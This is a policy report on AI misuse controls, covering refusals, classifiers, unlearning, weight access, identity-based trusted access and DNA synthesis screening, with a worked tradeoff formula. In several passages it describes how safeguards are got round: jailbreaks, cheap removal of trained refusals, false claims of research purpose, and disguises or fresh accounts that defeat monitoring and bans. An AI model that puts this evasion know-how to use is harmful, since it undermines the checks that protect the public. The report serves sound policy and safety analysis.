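# Restricting AI capabilities to prevent misuse: assumed and actual effects

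## What counts as misuse and where it can be stopped

AI misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. People have used AI to automate fraud, make sexual images of others without their consent and write malicious software, and many researchers expect that some will seek its help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers and governments can respond in roughly three ways. They can limit what an AI system can do or provide for everyone. They can grant access according to who is asking and why. Or they can keep access broad and strengthen defences against misuse, for example by patching software or checking orders for dangerous materials. Supporters of these approaches disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about facts.

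### The definition and its rivals

The definition above comes from *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The definition excludes accidents and incompetent use. By this definition, someone who asks a chatbot for a fatal dose in order to kill has misused it, but a patient who trusts its wrong advice about a dose has not.

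Other sources define misuse differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also counts the wrong medical advice as misuse, although nobody in the case meant any harm. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) includes use for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", which covers staff who use AI tools without their employer's approval. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) cites a definition of misuse as malicious reuse that violates the technology's intended purpose. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German academy of engineering acatech, describes misuse as misappropriation that has bad consequences and always involves human intent. These differences affect counts of misuse, and a count that includes bad medical advice and unapproved office software is poor evidence for withholding capabilities from criminals.

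In definitions of misuse, "harmful" is harder to define than "intentional". Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harmful" is value-laden, which makes misuse a "contentious and political concept", and they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, starts from the fact that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. An operator who can suppress a model's outputs can suppress whatever they dislike. The paper's strictest definition of misuse includes applying safety methods in ways that violate internationally recognised human rights, so the developer or the government may be the one committing misuse. This difficulty is much smaller for toxins and computer break-ins than for speech, since hardly anyone defends the harmful use.

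### From a design to a poisoning

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell break misuse into a sequence they call the Misuse Chain: an actor gains the necessary capabilities and misuses them, harm follows, and society responds. Each stage offers a chance to intervene. In their example of fake pornography of real people, a developer can block sexual images at the start, a social media company can stop the pictures from spreading, and a court can punish whoever made them.

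An AI-designed toxin shows how far the first stage of misuse is from the harm. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program they had built from public data and software to propose new drug molecules, and reversed its scoring so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the altered program produced more than 40,000 candidates, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. The episode is the usual example of "dual-use" technology because changing one setting turned a program for designing medicines into one for designing poisons. "Dual-use" here means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, while the older sense of the term referred to civilian and military uses.

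To poison someone with a molecule from a list, a misuser still needs ingredients, equipment and the skill to use them. The international regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention has long focused on this stage, restricting chemicals and their precursors more than information about them. For a protein toxin such as ricin, the missing input is the DNA that encodes it. Specialised manufacturers make DNA to order, a step that Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call a "key choke point" in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

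Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his colleagues tested this choke point by using AI tools to generate about 76,000 altered blueprints for 72 harmful proteins and running them through the software that manufacturers use to screen orders. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones. After the team and its partners patched the software, it missed about 3%. Getting from discovery to worldwide distribution of the patch took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team worked entirely on computers, so the 3% is a share of designs, and nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would still be poisonous. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience added that "close to zero" people have ever tried to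 order malicious proteins, which is reassuring about the past but also means that real attackers have hardly tested the screening.

The next stages are the act and the harm. Anderljung and Hazell doubt that anyone can do much to limit the harm of a chemical attack, because there are so many places to attack and the injuries are so severe. Governments can stockpile medical treatments and the police can look for the culprit, but it is best for the police to step in while the attacker is still planning. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour early controls for toxins, although for most misuse they prefer later ones, which can take account of what a person did.

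The AI's contribution to such an attack is called "uplift", meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has the AI with a group that has only the internet. For weapons, they mostly have to use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because the real experiment could break national law or a treaty.

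### Seven points of control

A model is the trained program that produces answers. A system is the model plus whatever the developer puts around it, such as filters and user accounts. Controls can act on the model, on the rest of the system, or on something outside the system.

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the *training data*, which changes what the model can do. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and Stability AI removed sexual content before training Stable Diffusion 2.0. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, rates filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also warns that filtering huge multilingual datasets is costly and error-prone, and that whether a text is harmful often depends on context.

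After a model has been trained, a developer can use *further training to suppress an ability*. "Unlearning" algorithms, for instance, aim to remove knowledge of biological threats from a finished model. This is also meant to change what the model can do, but the ability may survive in a dormant form and return with more training. Tamper resistance measures how much more training a model withstands before that happens.

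*Refusals* change what the model will do but leave its knowledge in place. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline, or has people or other AI systems score its answers. A user can still get the knowledge by finding wording that gets round the refusal, known as a jailbreak. Clifford reports in *Preventing AI Misuse* that, at the time of GPT-4, OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82%, but users still jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release. Current models resist most of the old jailbreaks, but people keep finding new ones.

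A *safeguard classifier* is a smaller AI system that screens requests or outputs and blocks or redirects those it flags. It changes what the whole system will do without changing the main model. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system told users when this happened. Classifiers can produce false positives, which occur when a safeguard treats a harmless request as harmful, as when DALL-E 2 refused a prompt for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be stricter than ideal and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so it is not a false positive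 rate.

*Account rules* control who may use the model. A provider can check customers' identities, compare them with lists of known scammers, and warn or ban people whose requests form a worrying pattern. These measures require keeping records. Anthropic now requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models. It promises not to train on this data, but business customers have to accept the loss of privacy to use these models.

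*Access to the weights* also determines who may use the model, and it affects nearly every control described so far. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall the copies, and the developer cannot ban users or monitor what they do. Users can easily remove filters, which in early versions of Stable Diffusion meant deleting a few lines of code. Trained refusals are not much harder to remove. Clifford cites a study in which researchers reversed them in several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

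The last place to stop misuse is *non-AI inputs*. Controls here limit what a person can do with a model's output, without restricting the model or its users. They have advanced most in biology. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a legal duty to screen DNA orders (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). FAI, a US think tank, helped to organise the letter. On November 5 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. It also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in the laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but as NTI's *New U.S. DNA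 screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out, it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close that gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and expects that US market rules may push foreign suppliers to screen as well.

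### Capability restriction or purpose-based control

A capability restriction limits what a system can do or will provide, whatever the user's purpose. The result of a purpose-based control depends on who the user is or what they appear to intend. If the same request gets a different result when the person or their stated reason changes, the control is purpose-based. Filtering training data is a capability restriction, because the model can't provide what it never learned, whoever is asking. Banning an account is a purpose-based control. Refusals and classifiers can be either, depending on what the developer trained them to react to.

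A refusal triggered by stated intent is a purpose-based control, even if the developer built it with the same training methods as a blanket refusal. For example, two people might ask how a common pesticide affects the heart, and the system might refuse only the one who mentions wanting to poison a relative. The weakness of this kind of control is that users choose what to disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got past filters on biological and chemical topics by claiming to need the information for legitimate research.

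A rule that bars everyone from a certain country is harder to classify. It is a purpose-based control because the result depends on who the user is, but nationality is a very crude proxy for purpose. The rule blocks a cancer researcher as well as a spy, so to both of them it looks like a capability restriction. The US government applied similar reasoning to hardware in October 2022, when it restricted exports of AI chips to China to prevent what it considers Chinese misuse, such as domestic surveillance.

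The hardest case is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model sold with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, an early form of what the industry calls trusted access. For people who have only Fable 5, the cybersecurity block is a capability restriction, because criminal hackers and professional security testers both get the weaker model's answer. The choice of who receives Mythos 5 is based on purpose. It helps to keep the consequences of these two decisions separate. The restriction is responsible if a professional tester cannot do her job with Fable 5, while the vetting has failed if an approved user of Mythos 5 attacks a hospital.

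Anderljung and Hazell's wider category of "capability interventions" includes user restrictions such as identity checks and bans, along with controls on chips and chemical ingredients. In a later version of the paper, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (2025), Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel also defend control over who can access a model. Much of what they support therefore counts as purpose-based control in this report, and their conclusion that restrictions are sometimes warranted is not in itself an argument for withholding an ability from everyone.

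### Five questions of fact

Someone could accept all these definitions and still not know which of the three approaches to back. That depends largely on five questions.

1. Is the ability gone? A restriction that a jailbreak or some cheap retraining can undo may still slow people down, but it does not take the ability away from a determined misuser.
2. Was it what the misuser lacked? A toxin design is of little use to someone who cannot make the toxin, and of little extra use to someone who already has a recipe.
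3. Do substitutes exist? Substitution means that a blocked user reaches the same end with another model, tool or source. The easier it is, the less a single developer's restriction achieves, and the stronger the case for spending on defences.
4. Can a developer recognise purpose? Purpose-based control needs a way to tell the security professional from the thief when both type the same words and one of them is willing to lie.
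5. What do legitimate users lose? Every false positive falls on somebody with a harmless reason to ask, and in biology and cybersecurity that person may be working on the defences.

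## The case for restricting what AI systems can do

Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities is usually a clumsy way to prevent misuse, but sometimes warranted. Others go further and want governments to treat the most dangerous AI much as they treat enriched uranium. Anthropic had its own reasons for blocking nearly all biology requests when it launched Claude Fable 5.

### When a blunt tool is worth using

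Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The harm can extend well beyond the person whose request fails. For example, if developers keep academics away from the most advanced models for fear of misuse, society learns less about what those models can do and where they go wrong. Preventing misuse can also have wide benefits. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it, which would make email far less useful.

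Restrictions tend to do badly on this tradeoff because they act long before anyone comes to harm. When someone asks a chatbot for the best ways to hack a network, the developer usually cannot tell whether the network belongs to that person, whereas the police can find out after a break-in. Later interventions are usually better targeted because they can take account of what a person produced and how they used it. Societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by catching and punishing people afterwards, but there are many exceptions. Internet providers block piracy sites, and commercial drones come with geofences, virtual boundaries at which the drone stops and hovers. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats some chemicals from the final stage of production as weapons in their own right.

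Anderljung and Hazell argue that a restriction is easier to justify when later interventions fail, the harm is very large, or the restriction hardly affects legitimate use.

Anderljung and Hazell use nuclear weapons as an example of later interventions failing. A nuclear weapon is very hard to defend against, and missile defences may make a confrontation more likely. States can threaten to retaliate, but that risks an escalation they would rather avoid, so they try to stop the weapons from spreading. Anderljung and Hazell see similar reasoning behind the American controls on AI chips, since the US government has little say over what the Chinese government does with AI once it has the hardware. Chemical weapons also fit the pattern.

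The comparison with nuclear weapons explains why someone would want a restriction better than it shows that one would work. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce and very hard to make, whereas MegaSyn's toxin designs required only public data and software and an old laptop. Anderljung and Hazell accept that, for toxins, controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more than controls on the AI.

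Harm can be "very large" because it outweighs the benefits of the capability, as with DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from pictures of people and had next to no legitimate use. A restriction that makes such an app worthless is "a blessing, not a curse". Harm can also be large in absolute terms even though the benefits are larger, as Anderljung and Hazell believe is the case for drug-discovery software that could design poisons. They would not ban it, but they think the danger justifies devoting substantial resources to a well-targeted restriction. Developers could keep such models on their own servers, filter out compounds above a certain toxicity and log who generated what. Researchers working on countermeasures could apply for an exemption. A determined poisoner might still train their own model, but Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is worth reducing the number of people who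 can do harm. Their reply assumes that some would-be poisoners could use a finished model but not build one.

The restrictions that hardly affect legitimate use are mostly ones that make later steps against misuse easier. An invisible watermark in an AI-generated image does not bother an honest user, but it helps a social media company label or remove a fake. A developer can also look at a user's behaviour over many requests, which reveals more than any single prompt, and then investigate the account or reduce its access. Anderljung and Hazell advise keeping the details of such methods quiet, because people who know them can evade them, just as drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there. These measures are sensible, but few of them restrict capabilities, since an image generator that adds watermarks can still make the image. The part of their case that affects legitimate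 use least therefore supports monitoring and tracing more than withholding an ability.

Anderljung and Hazell's case for restriction is weakest for spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. A good phishing email reads much like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write one would often refuse to write the other. Motivated fraudsters could probably retrain a model to get round the refusal. An email provider can scan incoming messages for signs of fraud without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Anderljung and Hazell still want developers to log suspicious requests, but they suspect that measures protecting the recipient will be the most effective.

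Anderljung and Hazell are less clear about how the three conditions combine. The summary of their 2023 preprint joins them with "and", as if a restriction had to meet all of them, while the body of the paper treats each as a factor in favour of restriction. The difference matters a great deal in biology, where the possible harm is enormous and later defences are weak, but the knowledge that would help make a weapon also helps make vaccines. A strict reading might therefore rule out a broad restriction that a looser reading would allow. In the 2025 version, written with Moritz von Knebel, they say that restrictions are warranted "in some circumstances" when these conditions hold. This slightly weaker claim leaves room for cases that meet the conditions but still do not justify a restriction.

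### Putting numbers on the tradeoff

The 2023 preprint also contains a formula for judging an intervention. It multiplies two ratios:

**Value Ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

**Targetedness Ratio** = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The Value Ratio is all the harm that people do with a system divided by all the good they get from it. The true-positive rate is the share of misuses that the intervention catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it catches. The "effects" are how much of the harm or value disappears when the intervention catches a use. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 means the intervention does more good than damage.

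Anderljung and Hazell's preprint defines the Targetedness Ratio in words as the percentage fall in the value of uses divided by the percentage fall in harm, but its equation is the inverse. They must have meant the equation, because they treat a high ratio as desirable throughout, and under the verbal definition the least targeted restriction would score highest.

An invented example shows how the formula works. Suppose that people misuse an AI system 1,000 times a year, doing 500 units of harm each time, and use it legitimately a million times, getting 1 unit of value each time. The Value Ratio is 1/1,000 × 500, or 0.5, so the system does twice as much good as harm. The developer adds a filter that catches 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses. When the filter catches a legitimate request, the user loses its whole value. When it catches a misuse, the harm falls by half on average, because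 some misusers give up and others manage with something worse. The Targetedness Ratio is 90 × 0.5, or 45, and multiplying the two ratios gives 22.5. The filter prevents 225,000 units of harm and loses 10,000 units of legitimate value.

Now suppose that a similar system without a filter is easily available. Nearly all the blocked misusers switch to it, so blocking them reduces the harm they do by only 2%. The filter is as accurate as before, but the result falls to 0.9, so the restriction does net harm. The table includes other changes.

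| Case | Harm prevented | Value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking halves the harm of a caught misuse | 225,000 | 10,000 | 22.5 |
| Substitution cuts that effect to 2% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 |
| Substitution, but blocked legitimate users keep 80% of the value | 9,000 | 2,000 | 4.5 |
| No substitution, but the filter catches 30% of legitimate uses | 225,000 | 300,000 | 0.75 |
| No substitution, but better defences cut the harm of each misuse to 10 | 4,500 | 10,000 | 0.45 |

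The formula has no separate term for the failure of later interventions. As the last row shows, the harm of a misuse accounts for it, so that harm has to mean the harm that remains after those interventions. If software companies patch quickly or hospitals have the right antidote, each misuse does less damage and the same filter is harder to justify. Two people can therefore agree on the formula and the filter's accuracy but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how well later defences will work.

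Even in the favourable first case, about 92% of the requests the filter blocks are harmless, because it catches 10,000 legitimate uses along with 900 misuses. A safeguard can be wrong nearly every time it blocks something and still prevent far more harm than it causes. Anderljung and Hazell think filters on image generators will probably also produce many more false positives than true ones. A filter might reject "breast stroke" as sexual but allow a violent picture that someone has requested as a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

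The 22.5 deserves little weight because Anderljung and Hazell offered no real estimates and listed them among the research they wanted others to do. One of the few real figures in the preprint comes from a classifier that OpenAI released in 2023 to detect AI-written text. Its true-positive rate was 26% and its false-positive rate was 9%, a ratio of about 3, compared with 90 in the example. Detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting misuse, but a misuse filter with the same ratio would lower the first result in the table to about 0.7.

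Averages can also mislead when a few people cause most of the harm. The 500,000 units of harm in the example could come from 999 trivial misuses and one terrible attack. A filter that catches 90% of misuses might then stop 900 trivial ones and miss the attacker, who has the strongest reason to keep rewording the request until it works. This is a serious problem with biological weapons, where the case for restriction rests on rare, extreme events. The formula still works in principle, but only if the true-positive rate is measured for the attackers who cause most of the harm, and developers have the least data about them.

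### Treating AI like enriched uranium

Anderljung and Hazell would judge each restriction separately, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a general policy of non-proliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Much of their paper is about how superpowers might deter each other from racing to build AI that far surpasses humans. But deterrence requires a predictable opponent, and they do not expect terrorist groups and small pariah states to be predictable, so they would limit the AI capabilities available to these "rogue actors".

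Their main premise is that AI often favours the attacker. They would restrict a dual-use technology if it helped attackers more than defenders and could cause a catastrophe, and spread it widely if it helped defenders more. In biology, they argue that a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and that many viruses have no cure. Their claim about cybersecurity is narrower, because they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient. They worry mainly about power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. Operators may leave a known flaw unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt the service, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. The defender has to find and fix every flaw, since an attacker needs only one.

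The argument relies heavily on this premise, which is weaker for software than for biological viruses because defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first. Anderljung and Hazell mention that defenders could eventually become invulnerable, if it is possible to write code without flaws. That would not help a water company that cannot install the patch, but it suggests that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly people repair flaws, which governments and companies can change. The balance in biology is harder to shift because developing and testing a medicine takes so long.

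Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of control. The first, "compute security", applies to the specialised chips that developers use to train and run large models. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they belonged. Changes to the chips' built-in software could help. A chip can estimate its position from signal delays to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country, and it could switch itself off if moved to a country where it wasn't allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this effort by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

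That correlation is a good reason to think that a terrorist group without many chips could not train a leading model. It is much weaker evidence that the group could not use a model somebody else had trained, or a small specialised one such as MegaSyn, which no chip control would have stopped.

"Information security" is meant to keep the weights of finished models out of the wrong hands. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to limit which employees can access the weights, watch for insiders who might leak them, and share intelligence about threats with governments. These measures are meant to stop well-funded terrorists but not superpowers. Shutting out the best state spies could take years, they argue, and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies. They think the public release of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater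 threat than its theft by a rival state, because a release is irreversible. So they suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They do not object to open-weight models in general, and say that open release has clear benefits and can help safety research.

Their third control, "AI security", covers models that people use through a company's own service. They recommend trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests that it is working on weapons. They are fairly confident in these methods and point to systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. This is encouraging, but less so if the attacker who succeeds posts the method online, because others then don't have to start from scratch. They would also have governments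 test the safeguards, and would presume developers partly responsible if somebody used their AI to cause serious harm.

The proposal combines a capability restriction for the general public with purpose-based control for professionals. A virologist could get access to dangerous biology after an identity check, and a company could remove some safeguards for business customers while keeping them for new anonymous accounts. For this to work, the identity checks have to keep out the few dangerous people who have, or can fake, a professional affiliation.

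Non-proliferation also needs rival governments to cooperate. Withholding a model's weights in one country achieves little if companies in another country publish the weights of a comparable model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation, and they expect China to have the same interest in keeping AI from terrorists. They also cite an American programme that helped to secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse. But those agreements were between governments that controlled physical stockpiles. An agreement on AI would have to bind private companies, some of which make a point of releasing their models.

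Hendrycks and colleagues call non-proliferation "not a permanent solution" and value it for the time it gives governments to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" and thinks societies should plan around it instead of hoping to prevent proliferation. If the delay is the main benefit, a restriction should be judged partly by how people use the time, because a delay without preparation mostly postpones the harm.

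### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations because it did not think existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Less than three months later, it was selling a public version, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The broad block on biology and chemistry helped make this possible.

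Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it gave two reasons for no longer being sure that this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced people seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. To support the second point, it described a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in some gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

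The test shows that a general-purpose model can do a useful piece of virus design. That is still far from making a weapon, and Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The near-total block was a response more to uncertainty about a dangerous capability than to proof of one. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic treats them as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons. It concludes that they do not cross its threshold for helping with new ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

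In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic explained that it had not simply blocked the dangerous part of biology because harmful and beneficial work can require the same steps. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

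These are different misusers from the ones who worry Hendrycks and colleagues most. A state weapons programme already has scientists and laboratories, so a model helps it only by doing something that experts cannot easily do themselves. It is also the misuser most likely to have access to another model. A terrorist group might learn much more from the same answers, but it may have nobody who can apply them in a laboratory. So the argument for blocking depends on the model adding to what experts can do in the first case, and on knowledge being what the amateurs lack in the second.

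Anthropic also reasoned that a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months to develop, and that it would have had to hold back the whole model until then. It chose to launch quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Compared with no launch, the block did biologists very little harm, since they could still use the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. This is like the third row of the table, where blocked users keep most of the value, although a misuser also gets the weaker model's answer.

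Launching with the broad block hurt biologists much more than launching with a good narrow filter would have, because they lost access to the better model for work that was nearly all harmless. The case for the broad block therefore depended on the narrow filter not being ready, and Anthropic presented the block as temporary. In August the company replaced the original classifier with a narrower one, but continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design.

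## The case for deciding by user and purpose

Anthropic's block on biology applied equally to vaccine researchers and would-be poisoners. Supporters of purpose-based control think this is a mistake, because the danger depends on the user as well as the model.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might ask this to fix the flaws before anyone exploits them, while a thief who has obtained the code might ask it in order to break in. A better filter doesn't help, because the wording and the correct answer are the same in both cases. Refusing both requests leaves the programmer's flaws unfixed, and answering both helps the thief. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI concluded that risk "isn't defined by the model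 alone" and also depends on the user, the evidence for trusting them and the access they have.

A uniform limit may hurt defenders more than attackers. OpenAI expected several providers to offer capable models soon, some of them open-weight. A criminal can switch to one of these models immediately, while a hospital's security team may have to use whatever its employer has approved. Defenders also have little time during an attack. In *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, could not use frontier models while responding to an incident.

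In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gave examples of how it treats users differently. The first prompt asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 got a warning or a refusal, while a verified defender got the attack code. The second prompt asked the model to try the attack on a live website. The verified defender also got a refusal for this, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, wrote the attack and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it intends the system to behave but not how reliably the system behaves that way.

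### From an identity check to a prosecution

Purpose-based control usually starts with an identity check. OpenAI uses a company called Persona to check applicants' government IDs and also considers signals such as device health, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and requires organisations to give their legal name, address and registration number.

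A passport shows who someone is but not what they intend to do, so providers also look for signals of trust, such as evidence of past honest work. For example, a penetration testing firm, which breaks into its clients' systems to find weaknesses, can show Anthropic a professional accreditation or recent public credit for reporting a software flaw. These take time to earn, which keeps out applicants who have just made up a company, but a skilled professional who has turned to crime might have both.

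The provider then assigns a tier of access, which determines which models the user can use and which safeguards still apply. The provider requires more evidence for more dangerous work.

Once the user has access, the provider logs requests and answers, and automated monitors flag suspicious ones. A reviewer can then look at the whole account and decide whether to ban it. A question about a company's login page means little by itself, but it is more suspicious if the same person has also asked how to hide their traces on that company's servers.

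The last instrument is criminal law. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime in most countries, whether or not the intruder uses AI, and the police can use a log attached to a verified name to identify a suspect. An identity check may therefore deter someone even if nobody can tell what they intend. It will do much less to deter a hacker who works for a government or lives somewhere the police do not cooperate.

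### Catching repeat offenders

A provider can tolerate answering some harmful requests if it can detect and ban the people who keep making them. Suppose a small group of amateurs wants to build a biological weapon and needs a model's expert advice at every stage, perhaps 100 dangerous answers, and the provider's monitoring catches each dangerous request only 5% of the time. The chance of catching at least one of the 100 requests is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The provider can then ban the group and call the police, probably before the group has everything it needs.

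Monitoring does not have to be very good to achieve this. The provider's staff could read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests and still succeed if those included one in 20 of the dangerous ones.

| Dangerous requests needed | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The argument works well for most cybercrime. Criminals can already hire hackers, and AI mainly makes the labour cheaper, so the damage grows with the number of requests answered. A provider that blocks all but a few of them therefore prevents most of the harm.

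This approach fails when a single answer is enough for a catastrophe, which might be the case if a model could design a toxin that no human expert could. AI agents make this problem worse. In February 2026, OpenAI was already describing models that could work alone for hours or even days, so one instruction may now accomplish as much as 100 questions. The provider then has to monitor what the model does during the task and be ready to interrupt it.

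The formula also assumes that each request gives the provider a new, independent chance to catch the attacker. An attacker who finds a disguise that always works is no more likely to be caught after a hundred requests than after one. The number of attackers matters too. If 200 groups each had a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one would get all its answers would be about 70%, though a provider that kept discovering serious plots would have to tighten its safeguards or close the service.

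Bans fail if people can easily open new accounts. In the example, the provider would catch the group about five times in 100 requests. The group could easily replace five accounts if each needs only an email address, but would struggle if each needs a different person with a passport. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions that companies often use thousands of fake accounts for distillation, or extracting a model's abilities from its answers.

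Deciding by user and purpose also requires logs. Under "zero data retention", a provider does not keep a customer's requests and answers, so it can screen each request as it arrives but cannot look back over the account for a pattern. This is why OpenAI warned in April that customers with its more permissive models might not get zero data retention. It was especially concerned about customers who reach the models through another company's platform, because it may know less about who they are and what they are doing.

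### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot, with automated identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for teams that needed more access. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In August, with *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table lists the rules as OpenAI now describes them.

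| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Penetration testing, writing exploits, researching vulnerabilities |
| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on more general models, including the newest, and access to specialised cyber models |

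An individual applicant must be an adult with a paid plan, pass the identity check and own a hardware security key, a small physical device used for logging in. OpenAI also considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users normally still have to turn on the reduced refusals, which are off by default in newer versions of OpenAI's software.

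Blue access makes much less difference than Red access for the most sensitive work. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model. Blue removes the filters around Sol, but OpenAI has also trained Sol itself to refuse these requests.

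These percentages reflect how often a model agrees to help more than how skilled it is. In ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol evidently has the skill and will use it in some settings, so a stolen Blue account could be more useful to a criminal than the 2.0% suggests.

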